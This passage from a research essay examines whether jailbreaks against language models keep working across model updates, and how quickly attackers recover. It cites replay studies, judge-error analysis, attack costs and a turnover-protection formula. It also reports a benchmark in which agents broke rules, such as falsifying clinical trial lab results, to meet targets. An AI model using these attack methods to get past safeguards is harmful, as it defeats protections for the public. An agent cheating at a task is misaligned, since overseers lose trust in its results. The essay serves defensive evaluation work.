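Many of the questions are harmless, such as one about managing a suspected bowel disease. The judge model checked only whether the response answered the question, so answers to harmless questions count as successful attacks. For fraud, illegal activity and physical harm, the collected prompts got answers to only two or three of the 30 questions in each category. Takemoto found the same contrast with a separate set of 50 requests for harmful help, where the collected prompts succeeded on 8% and the fresh ones on 80%. By November, the old prompts rarely worked on the requests that OpenAI had most reason to block, but a simple automated method still got answers to most of them.

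The collected prompts did even worse on GPT-4, where they succeeded on 35.4% of the questions, compared with 46.9% for the plain questions. Takemoto suggests this is because people had written many of the prompts for GPT-3.5. A tester who recorded only the 35.4% would have concluded that more than a third of the attacks carried over to GPT-4, even though attackers would have succeeded more often without the prompts.

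### An update in the middle of a test

Takemoto compared versions retrospectively. Chu, Liu and colleagues happened to be testing OpenAI's models every two weeks for *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024, later published as JailbreakRadar) when one of the models changed. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the name gpt-3.5-turbo from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024.

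Chu and colleagues tested attacks with 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories. They used GPT-4 to judge the responses and counted an attack as successful only if the response did more than rephrase the question, gave the information the attacker wanted and contained some of the requested content. GPT-4's judgments matched those of human graders on about 95% of 640 responses.

After the update, success fell for every method except PAIR. The update stopped most human-written prompts from working, along with most attacks that disguise a question by encoding it or translating it into a language in which the model has had little safety training. Three automated methods, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, held fairly steady. GPTFuzz makes random changes to human-written jailbreaks and keeps those that work. PAIR has a second model rewrite the prompt in response to the target's answers. TAP does the same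 but explores several lines of rewriting at once and drops the unpromising ones.

The human-written prompts stay the same in every round, so the test replays those attacks exactly. Chu and colleagues don't specify in their account of the test whether they reran the automated searches each round or reused earlier prompts. If they reused them, the steady results for PAIR and TAP would mean that saved machine-written prompts can still work after an update. If they reran the searches, the results would confirm only that newly generated attacks still work.

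GPT-4's results changed little over the same period, with small declines for one human-written prompt and one encoding. The name gpt-4 referred to the June 2023 snapshot throughout, so these results don't show whether old attacks survive updates to GPT-4. They are more useful as a control, because they show how much success rates drift when the provider has announced no change, either by chance or, as Chu and colleagues suspect, because of small unannounced updates. The February drop on GPT-3.5 was clearly larger than this drift.

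The same study compares three generations of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Three popular human-written jailbreaks worked on between 13% and 20% of the questions with Llama 2, at most 2% with Llama 3, and none with Llama 3.1. Over the same generations, the success rate for forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak rose from 31% to 39%. The newer models were far more likely to refuse anything that looked like a known jailbreak, so using these prompts made an attack less likely to succeed.

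Automated attacks made separately for each Llama model lost much less effectiveness. PAIR's success rate fell from 48% on Llama 2 to 41% on Llama 3.1, and TAP's from 44% to 43%. Neither was far above the 39% that plain questions achieved on Llama 3.1. The most effective method in the study combines a known type of jailbreak with a random search for extra text. It succeeded 88% of the time on both Llama 2 and Llama 3 but only 55% on Llama 3.1, so a new version can also weaken a strong attack made for that version.

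Updates may weaken human-written jailbreak prompts most because they are easy to recognise. These prompts average 677 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15 for the plain questions. Chu and colleagues also tested Prompt-Guard, a small filter that looks for jailbreaks. It cut GPTFuzz's average success from 55% to 1%, because GPTFuzz builds on human-written prompts and produces similar ones. TAP, which starts without a known jailbreak, fell only from 64% to 59%. An update that teaches a model to recognise familiar prompts should have a similarly uneven effect.

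### Later versions that were easier to attack

The updates discussed so far each weakened the old prompts, but Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness Over Time* that updates don't always weaken attacks, and that a later update can undo the gains from an earlier one. They tested successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, using the same 160 questions as Chu and colleagues. These methods refined their prompts using each target model's answers, so the results are closer to those of fresh attacks than to a replay of old prompts.

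The researchers also recorded how often each model rejected the starting prompts, before any refinement, which is the closest the study comes to testing fixed attacks. The table below shows the share of attempts that got through, calculated as 100% minus the rejection rate. The rejection rates come from a revision of the preprint (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) that added models from 2024.

| Version | Starting prompts | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
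|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 28.7% | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0% | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 2.5% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 46.3% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.8% | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 15.0% | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 30.6% | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% |

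The GPT-3.5 rows fit what Chu and colleagues saw in February 2024. Between the June and January versions, the starting prompts almost stopped working, while PAIR and TAP did as well as before. This isn't independent confirmation, because the two teams share several members and their questions. The rows also cover the November version, which the biweekly test missed because the name gpt-3.5-turbo never pointed to it. That version resisted all three methods better than the June or January version did, and much of the improvement was gone by January.

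The November result for GPTFuzz also qualifies Takemoto's finding that fresh attacks are unaffected by updates. GPTFuzz's success rate fell by 42 percentage points between June and November, while Takemoto's method stayed above 80%. The drop was probably larger for GPTFuzz because it starts from human-written jailbreaks, which the November version had been updated to refuse. How well an attacker keeps up with updates therefore depends on whether the search for new prompts starts from old ones.

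On GPT-4, the starting prompts with no attack applied succeeded 46.3% of the time in June 2023, 8.8% in November and 30.6% the following April. Attackers and defenders therefore both have a reason to keep old attacks, and defenders have a reason to rerun them on every new version instead of treating a blocked attack as permanently fixed. The no-attack rate matters here too, because TAP's 37.5% on the June version was lower than the 46.3% for the prompts it started from.

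Liu and colleagues suspect that safety work in the November version of GPT-3.5 harmed its other abilities. That version often failed to follow formatting instructions. It scored 18.9% on one test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 87.4% for the June version and 74.2% for the January one. To check whether safety training could have this effect, the researchers further trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at three of the classification tasks. OpenAI has not said why the January version was easier to attack, but a provider that must restore lost abilities has a reason to relax its safeguards.

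Successive versions often differ in size as well as training, so it can be hard to tell which difference changed a model's resistance to attack. Shang, Wei and Bai (2025) ask in *Evolving Security in LLMs* whether newer versions are more secure than their predecessors, and they treat the effect of size as a separate question. In the Llama results, size and training both seem to matter. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the smallest conversation-tuned model became more resistant to PAIR and TAP, while the largest became less resistant to both. Liu and colleagues write that the largest untuned Llama 3 resisted attacks best of the large versions, but in the preprint's table it has the lowest rejection rate for every method.

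The difference between fixed and refined prompts is clearest in the Qwen results. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 rejected the starting prompts more often than any earlier model of that size, but it did worse than its predecessors once automated methods had refined those prompts. The 72-billion-parameter models also rejected nearly all the starting prompts, but newer versions were no safer against refined ones. Newer versions resisted both kinds of prompt better only among the smallest Qwen models. A company that tested its updates only with well-known jailbreaks would have seen an improvement each time.

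### Fixed attacks on recent models

Evidence from newer models is more favourable to the defender in some respects. Liu and colleagues found that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o resisted the automated attacks better than earlier versions, which they attribute to the attention jailbreaks received that year. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on eight GPT and four Llama models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly among models of the same family.

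*JailMeter* uses a stricter standard than most of the earlier studies, counting a response as a success only if it gives concrete and complete help with the original request. Methods that repeatedly reword a question can change its meaning until the model answers something harmless, which a lax judge counts as a success. Takemoto's method has the same weakness, so its steady 80% success rate may overstate how much useful help an attacker could still get. The falling rates in *JailMeter* suggest that newer models are harder to exploit, but a success rate for a whole method doesn't show how many individual prompts stopped working because of an update.

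For Grok, there is only the unmeasured impression reported in *REPRO* that old attacks often carry over to later versions.

Anthropic has tested a fixed set of attacks on several Claude models. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Each is a template, sometimes combined with a cipher, that anyone can apply unchanged to a new question. The researchers used them to send 25 harmful biology requests to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and checked whether Anthropic's latest safeguard classifier would block the exchanges.

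The classifier blocked nearly every attempt with most of the templates, but one template got past it 84% of the time on two of the three models, and some complex ciphers did so between 52% and 92% of the time. The researchers also ran an automated search, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, against the deployed classifiers, and its prompts got past the latest one in 92% to 100% of cases. As with GPT-3.5, most of the archived attacks failed and a new search succeeded. But the researchers scored every attempt with the latest classifier, so the experiment can't show how much less effective the archived attacks had become since they were written.

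Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how well a model performs once a jailbreak has worked, so they gave jailbroken models multiple-choice science questions and compared their scores with normal ones. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five models tested, lost only 7.7% on average when allowed to reason at length. This was partly because the stronger models could decode ciphers that the weaker ones could not. A replay test that counts only refusals would miss this difference. After an update, an attacker may have fewer working prompts, but each may be more useful because the new model is better at the task.

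## A full test worked through: four generations of Gemma

Takemoto's replay test on GPT-3.5 covered eight months of updates to one commercial model. Mitra tested four generations of Gemma, released between 2024 and 2026, without a provider's filters or account checks. For each generation, Mitra ran an automated search three times, collecting a set of attacks each time, then sent every set unchanged to the other three generations, for a total of 12 searches and 36 replays.

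The replay rates fell sharply when Mitra revised the study in November 2026. The first version counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, and its headline replay rates of 14% to 46% still circulate. The revised version counts only answers that the judge model found harmful, and its replay rates are 1.4% to 7.9%.

### How the search builds a collection

The search starts from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. A program picks a request and applies one of six strategies, such as role-play or a false claim of authority. It may also disguise the text with one of five encodings before sending it to the model under attack. A small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, then scores the answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for an answer that is both harmful and relevant.

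The program files each prompt in a grid with one cell for every combination of strategy, encoding and harm category. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring prompt found so far. The program makes new prompts by altering and combining those in the grid. Each run went through 200 rounds of 50 prompts, or 10,000 in all.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) had introduced this method because automated attackers tend to find one trick that works and keep repeating it. The grid forces the search to stay varied. However, the method doesn't test attacks that build up over a real conversation. One of the six strategies imitates a conversation of several turns, but the program sends it as a single prompt. The search also needs some answers to score better than others. It made no progress on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where its best prompts all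 got the same middling score. A low success rate can therefore mean that this search got stuck, and a different one might do better.

Each cell in the grid keeps its best prompt even if that prompt never worked, so the final collection includes failures that a real attacker would throw away. The 33.7% success rate for a fresh attack on Gemma 3 means that about a third of this collection got harmful answers, not a third of the 10,000 prompts the program tried.

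### Fresh attacks, replays and plain requests

The table shows how often each generation gave a harmful answer to HarmBench's requests with no attack, and to the attacks the search built for that generation. The last column gives the non-refusal rate for those same attacks.

| Generation | Size (billions of weights) | Plain requests | Fresh attack | Fresh attack, non-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
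| Gemma 1 | 7 | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Fresh attacks did far better than replays on every generation. On Gemma 4, collections of prompts made for older generations got harmful answers 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 12.3% for a fresh attack. Rerunning the search on Gemma 4 would therefore give an attacker at least four times as many working prompts as reusing an old collection of the same size.

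We can also estimate how many of the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 3 still worked on Gemma 4. Of 1,000 prompts from the collections made for Gemma 3, 337 get a harmful answer on Gemma 3 and 24 do on Gemma 4. If all 24 were among the 337, then about 7% of the successful attacks (24/337) still worked. The true figure may be lower, because some of the 24 may be prompts that failed on Gemma 3.

The same calculation gives a looser limit for the change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to between 4.5% and 6.7% of the attacks made for other generations, and Gemma 2's own rate was 19.0%, so at most 35% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 2 could have still worked on Gemma 3.

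Replayed attacks often did no better than plain requests. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 11.3% of plain requests, a higher rate than any replayed collection achieved. On Gemma 4, the rate was 4.6% for plain requests and 2.8% for the best replayed collection.

The comparison is imperfect. The plain requests are the full HarmBench list, while a collection has a different mix of requests and spreads them over 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, many of which failed from the start. A fairer test would take only the prompts that had worked before and compare each one with the plain request it contains.

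### What the non-refusal rate hides

Gemma 2 failed to refuse 45.5% of the attacks made for it, and Gemma 3 failed to refuse 44.5% of the same attacks, so by that measure they worked almost as well on the new generation. But the share of attacks that produced harmful answers fell from 19.0% to at most 6.7%.

Mitra calculates that counting non-refusals overstates success by two to three times for fresh attacks and by 6 to 16 times for replays. The difference is probably larger for replays because the search kept prompts that got harmful answers from one model. Another model may not refuse the same prompt, but it may misread it or give a vague answer. The choice of criterion doesn't change the order of the four generations under fresh attack, but it does change which categories of request appear most successful. Copyright requests succeeded 100% of the time on every generation when measured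 by non-refusals, while cybercrime was the dominant category on the first three when measured by harmful answers.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example of a harmless non-refusal. They tested an attack that translates requests into languages in which models have had little training. Its measured success rate was 96.0% when they only checked the answers for common refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a judge model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of the 50 answers they read from one model, it had only translated the request back into English. The encoded prompts in Mitra's collections could easily produce the same kind of answer.

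Even a judge that checks for harm makes mistakes, which matter most when the true success rate is low. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six ways of judging jailbreaks with human labels. The best matched the human labels on 95.2% of 330 non-refusals. The method from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, matched them on 85.5%, but people rejected about a third of the successes it reported. The paper's figures imply that the JailbreakBench method labeled about 12% of the harmless answers as harmful. Gemma 4 failed to refuse 14% to 18% of the replayed attacks, so a judge with that error rate would report a success rate of around 2% even if none of the attacks had worked. The measured rates of 1.4% to 2.8% are therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

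Mitra's small judge was not very reliable either. The larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with only 34 of its 46 "harmful" labels. Kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.15 across all 52 re-graded answers. This is partly because the sample was so lopsided. If one judge calls nearly everything harmful, the two will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. The small judge marked only six of these answers harmless, so the sample also can't show how many harmful answers it missed.

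Errors of this size don't change the main result about old attacks. Suppose the larger judge is right that 12 in every 46 successes on Gemma 3 were false alarms, while all the successes on Gemma 4 were real. The fresh-attack rate on Gemma 3 would then be about 25%, and at most 10% of the successes, instead of 7%, would have carried over.

### Why a real attacker might keep more

Mitra set the models to give their most probable answer every time and sent each prompt once. Google DeepMind's documentation page for the model, *Gemma 4 31B*, recommends a setting with much more randomness. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten answers to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge gave one answer the lowest possible score and another the highest.

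An attacker can exploit this by asking again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 and got no successes in their main test. When they sent each request 100 times, their judge found at least one successful answer for half of them. Some of these may be false alarms, since a judge that checks 100 answers has many chances to make a mistake. Still, an attacker who sent each saved prompt many times would probably do better than Mitra's replay rates suggest. Repetition would also help plain requests and fresh attacks.

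Well-known jailbreaks may also last longer than prompts from an automated search. An undated report from Failure-First, a red-teaming project, found that a standard set of old jailbreaks succeeded 60% of the time on both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Between the same two generations, the success rate of attacks that nest one story inside another fell from 92% to 33%, and that of attacks that escalate gradually fell from 50% to 10%. This evidence is weak because the project tried the nested stories only 12 times on each generation and used several graders, one of them a Gemma model, without fully checking whether they agreed. It also conflicts with the tests on GPT-3.5, where human-written prompts lost the most effectiveness. Still, it is a reason not to apply the 7% figure to every kind of attack.

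### Why Gemma 3 was easier to break

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in all three runs, but three runs are too few to rule out chance. If Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 were equally easy to attack, there would be 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results between them. One gives Gemma 3 the three highest results and another gives it the three lowest, so chance alone would separate the two models completely 10% of the time. The first version of the study called the difference statistically significant, but the revised version calls it only directional. Gemma 2's results also had a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points between runs, compared with 1.3 for Gemma 3.

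The plain requests are stronger evidence of a real regression. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the 400 requests, up from 5.2% for Gemma 2. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

The judge could still have created part of the difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows how a judge that makes different mistakes on different models can make one look less safe than another. For example, Gemma 3 may write more detailed answers than Gemma 2, and a small judge may mistake detail for harm. But the judge's errors could explain the whole difference in fresh attacks only if its "harmful" labels were right just 56% as often for Gemma 3 as for Gemma 2.

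Mitra suspects that adding image input was the cause. It required large changes to the architecture, which may have disrupted what the model had learned about refusing text requests. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and resisted attacks best of all, so image input doesn't have to make a model less safe. Google may also have changed the training data or the safety training for unrelated reasons. Or the search may find more attacks that work on a more capable model, for instance because the model can read encodings that its predecessor couldn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because harmful answers to plain requests doubled as well.

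The models also grew with each generation, from 7 billion weights to 31 billion. Size alone can't explain the pattern, since the success rate fell, rose and fell again while size only increased. But the larger size may have contributed to Gemma 4's good results. Google also offers a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion weights, the same size as the Gemma 3 model in the study. Comparing those two would remove the difference in size, although the smaller Gemma 4 processes images differently from the one in the study.

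Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes Gemma 4 as safer than earlier Gemma models, with improvements in every category of content safety in tests without filters. Mitra's results are less even across categories. Cybercrime attacks almost stopped working on Gemma 4, but misinformation attacks still succeeded 52.8% of the time. If each harm category made up an equal share of the collection, misinformation would account for about 60% of successful attacks on Gemma 4.

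Misinformation also seems to have contributed heavily to the regression. The non-refusal rate in that category rose from 28.7% on Gemma 2 to 99.1% on Gemma 3, then fell only to 76.9% on Gemma 4. These two accounts of Gemma 4 may not conflict, because Google was probably testing for other things. Google DeepMind lists child sexual abuse, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment as examples of what its safety policies aim to prevent, but not misinformation. Gemma 4 was a serious setback for attackers who wanted help with hacking, but much less of one for those who wanted false news stories.

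### Regressions in other model families

Gemma is only one family, and attacks might carry over differently between versions of GPT or Claude. There is some evidence, from a different kind of test, that safety can get worse between generations in other families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave models 40 work assignments, each worded in two ways, that pressured them to break a rule to meet a target. In one, a model had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible, and it could reach the quota by falsifying the others' laboratory results.

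In four of nine families, a newer model had a higher share of runs with deliberate violations than its predecessor, and in the other five it had a lower share. Only two changes were too large to put down to chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20, and GPT's from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. In three of the families where the rate fell, the violations also became clearly less severe on average.

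Nobody was attacking the models in these tests, so the results don't show that the newer versions were easier to jailbreak. A model can get better at refusing harmful requests and also more willing to cheat at a legitimate task. But the results count against assuming that a successor is at least as safe as the model it replaces.

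## How long a new version takes to break

An attacker whose saved prompts stop working can look for new ones, so an update protects a model only until the attacker finds some that work. In the Gemma study, Mitra took about eight minutes to replay an old collection of attacks on another generation and about four hours to build a new collection. Even an update that broke every saved prompt would have delayed this attacker by only about four hours.

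### What to time

A tester measures how long after the new version's release an attack first gets an answer the model would normally refuse to give, and how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. A single answer can come quickly without mattering much. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes universal jailbreaks as recipes that reliably support a harmful project over many exchanges with the model.

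Testers use different standards for when a model counts as broken. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as hacking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how long experts take to find an attack that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Times measured by these two standards can't be compared directly.

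Testers should record working hours and calendar time separately, along with the number of queries and accounts they used and any attacks they already had. If they give up after 40 hours without breaking the model, they should record the result as "more than 40 hours". Leaving that result out of an average would make the model look easier to break than it is.

Testers should also time the same attack methods on the old version. Even then, the testers may have improved in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that outside testers who work on several launches refine their methods. Real attackers also get better with practice, which is a reason to repeat the measurement at every release.

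### Hours of expert work

UK AISI, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. By late 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its report compares two models released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got answers to requests about biological misuse. Breaking the later one took over seven hours and required a new attack.

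UK AISI credits the increase to extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repairs. It doesn't name the two models, so the later one may not be a successor to the earlier one. The improvement was also narrow. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. Davies calls time a rough metric.

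A more capable new version isn't necessarily harder to break. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The rest presumably depends largely on how much work each company puts into its defences.

By 2026, safeguards against malicious hacking requests also took hours to break. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5, released in April, that UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured.

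The pattern continued with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July. According to the security company Penligent, the system card reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. If OpenAI changed the safeguards between rounds, as it did during the testing of GPT-5.5, each round was a small test of turnover, and the testers still found jailbreaks that worked.

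Four private organisations had less success with GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. None found a jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the task well enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. The testers' failure is better evidence of a lasting obstacle than the earlier results, but we can't estimate a recovery time from it without knowing how long they spent.

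All these testers had help that an ordinary attacker lacks. OpenAI says it gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and access to its safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off some mitigations and account enforcement during testing. A lone outsider would probably need much longer than seven hours to find an attack, but could also wait for someone else to publish one, as the 10-minute result shows. For most attackers, recovery time is therefore how long it takes for someone to find an attack and share it.

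Public bounties could measure this better. F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) covers OpenAI's offer of $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. The date of the first valid entry and the number of people trying would show how long attackers without privileged access take to break a new version.

### The falling cost of automated search

Mitra's four-hour figure is for one H200, a data-centre chip, with a second, smaller chip running the judge model. Those four hours produced a collection of attacks, so the first success would have come sooner. All 12 searches, the 36 replays and some extra checks took about 60 hours of computing.

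Older methods took longer. Chu and colleagues timed ten automated attacks on their 160 forbidden questions. Average run times ranged from 338 minutes (GPTFuzz) to 2,162 minutes (GCG, which needs access to the model's weights), or about 2 to 14 minutes per question. PAIR took 701 minutes and TAP took 772. Several methods relied on calls to commercial models, whose speed varied with traffic, so Chu and colleagues recommend using the times only for rough comparisons. They counted most human-written prompts and simple encodings as taking no time, because an attacker can copy them.

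In their tests, AdvPrompter, which trains a separate model to write jailbreaks, took 1,324 minutes in total. Once trained, it needed only about 40 minutes to write prompts for all 160 questions. An attacker can reuse the trained model for many attacks, and if it still works after the target model is updated, only the 40-minute step has to be repeated.

Attackers also used to need time to turn a published method into working software. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automated this step with one AI model that plans the program from the research paper, another that writes it and a third that checks it. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, eight of them using only the paper that described the attack. The success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and the largest shortfall was 16 points. An attacker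 has to do this only once per method and can then run the program against every later version.

An attacker with dozens of known jailbreaks still has to find out which ones work on a new model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this like choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Its program starts by picking at random from 70 known jailbreaks and gradually favours those that succeed. Trying one jailbreak on each of the 9,036 practice requests takes 9,036 queries, while testing all 70 on each would take more than 630,000. In the best case, the method succeeded 97% of the time on average across 15 downloadable models.

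Shukla and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily update these choices when the target model changes. They kept each target fixed in their experiments, so they didn't measure how quickly the program would adjust to a new one. It would at least start with a ranking of the jailbreaks that worked on the old version.

Programs can also improve attack methods. *RedDarwin* (2026) describes a system that revises and combines attack procedures based on tests against four models. On three models not used in those tests, the improved procedures succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the originals. A newly released version is also a model that the attacker hasn't tested, so improving the procedures before the release can shorten the search for a successful attack afterwards.

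Researchers used FAR.AI's toolkit, which automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, to send several hundred thousand prompts to four commercial models. They estimate that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak covering every tested domain on Grok 4.5 for $58, or one for hacking alone for $24. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

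The $14,000 figure applies only to this toolkit. UK AISI's experts reportedly broke GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards within hours, probably because they could invent new attacks and had privileged access. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that its prices assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

Each new version makes the attacker pay for the search again, so the value of turnover depends on what a search costs. With a new version every 60 days, an attacker would pay about six times a year. That comes to about $350 for a weak model at $58 per search, which is trivial, and $84,000 for a strong model at $14,000 per search, which is a serious expense. If searches become cheaper, turnover helps less in both cases.

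Defenders also use automated search, on a much larger scale. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents), or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, one part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the compute for the model under attack. These totals don't show how much compute an attacker needs, because defenders try to find as many jailbreaks as possible and an attacker needs only one.

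### Estimating the protected time

We can combine these measurements into a rough estimate of what turnover achieves. Suppose that a provider replaces its model at intervals of *T* and that the attacker needs a time *r* to recover. There is also a chance *s* that the attacker still has a working attack after the change, in which case they lose no time. Otherwise they are locked out for *r* out of every *T*. The average share of time for which turnover protects the model is

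(1 − *s*) × *r*/*T*, when *r* is less than *T*.

If the provider releases a new version every 60 days, the recovery time is seven hours and no attacks survive the change, the model is protected for 7 of every 1,440 hours, or about 0.5% of the time. To protect it half the time, the provider would have to replace it every 14 hours. The table repeats the calculation for other recovery times, also assuming that no attacks survive.

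| Recovery time | Protected share, new version every 60 days | Protected share, new version every 7 days | Interval that protects half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.01% | 0.1% | 20 minutes |
| 7 hours | 0.5% | 4% | 14 hours |
| 36 hours | 2.5% | 21% | 3 days |
| 20 days | 33% | 100% | 40 days |

The 100% figure depends on each update erasing all progress in an unfinished search, as in the re-keying calculation. An attacker who keeps some progress from one version to the next could still succeed.

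Attacks that still work on a new version reduce all these figures. OpenAI tests new models, without the outer safeguards, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that other models wrote to attack earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and Astra refused 97.3%, so at most about 3% of the prompts that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol still worked on Astra. For hacking, refusals rose from 59.0% to 91.5%, so up to 21% of the prompts that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol could still have worked on Astra. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol refused only 79.8% of the hacking prompts, so as many as half of those that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol could still have worked on it.

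These figures may overstate the new models' resistance to attack, because OpenAI had used one of the attacking models to generate training data. That model wrote half the attack prompts, and a model kept out of training wrote the rest.

The chance *s* can also be much higher than the survival rate of a single prompt. If each prompt independently has a 3% chance of surviving, an attacker with 25 prompts has a 53% chance that at least one still works, and an attacker with 100 has a 95% chance. These percentages are probably too high for most attackers, because real prompts tend to fail together and a surviving prompt may get an answer the attacker no longer needs. For someone who relies on one or two universal jailbreaks, *s* should be close to the survival rate of a single attack.

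A typical recovery time can also understate protection. Suppose that attackers break nine versions in ten after seven hours, and the tenth stays unbroken for its full 60 days. The average protected share is then about 10%, roughly 20 times what it would be if every version broke in seven hours, and nearly all of it comes from the one unbroken version. A provider would gain far more from making such versions common than from releasing ordinary ones more often.

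### How account controls slow attackers down

Most of the recovery times above come from tests in which no one tried to block the attacker. Mitra's search sent 10,000 prompts, many of them openly harmful. If a provider closed an account after 500 of them, the same search would need 20 accounts. If each account took an hour to open, recovery would take 24 hours instead of four, and turnover every 60 days would protect the model 1.7% of the time. If each took a day, recovery would take about 20 days, and the model would be protected about a third of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show that opening accounts can take longer than the search itself.

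OpenAI can respond to an account that looks dangerous by monitoring it more closely, blocking more of its requests, restricting its access to advanced biology and hacking capabilities, or banning it. Companies that build services on OpenAI's models can label each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the rest.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model itself refuses more hacking requests from accounts assessed as higher risk. This could mislead an automated search as well as slow it down. Once the search triggers the stricter setting, it is testing a model that behaves differently from the one ordinary users get, and it may discard prompts that would have worked on a fresh account.

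Opening more accounts works less well against identity checks. OpenAI requires verification for its most permissive hacking and biology settings, and an attacker can't easily produce 20 verified identities. They might steal one, though, and OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts of trusted users. Attackers can also open ordinary accounts before a release and keep them in reserve, or do most of the search on a surrogate model and send the target only the most promising prompts. Either tactic would bring the recovery time back down.

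Account controls would slow attackers even if the model never changed, but turnover makes them more useful. Searching for new attacks is much more conspicuous than using one that already works, and each new version may force the attacker to search again. If the provider has a 20% chance of identifying and permanently excluding an attacker during each search, the attacker has a 26% chance of completing six searches without being excluded. The formula doesn't include this benefit, which could be larger than the benefit from the time attackers lose to searching.

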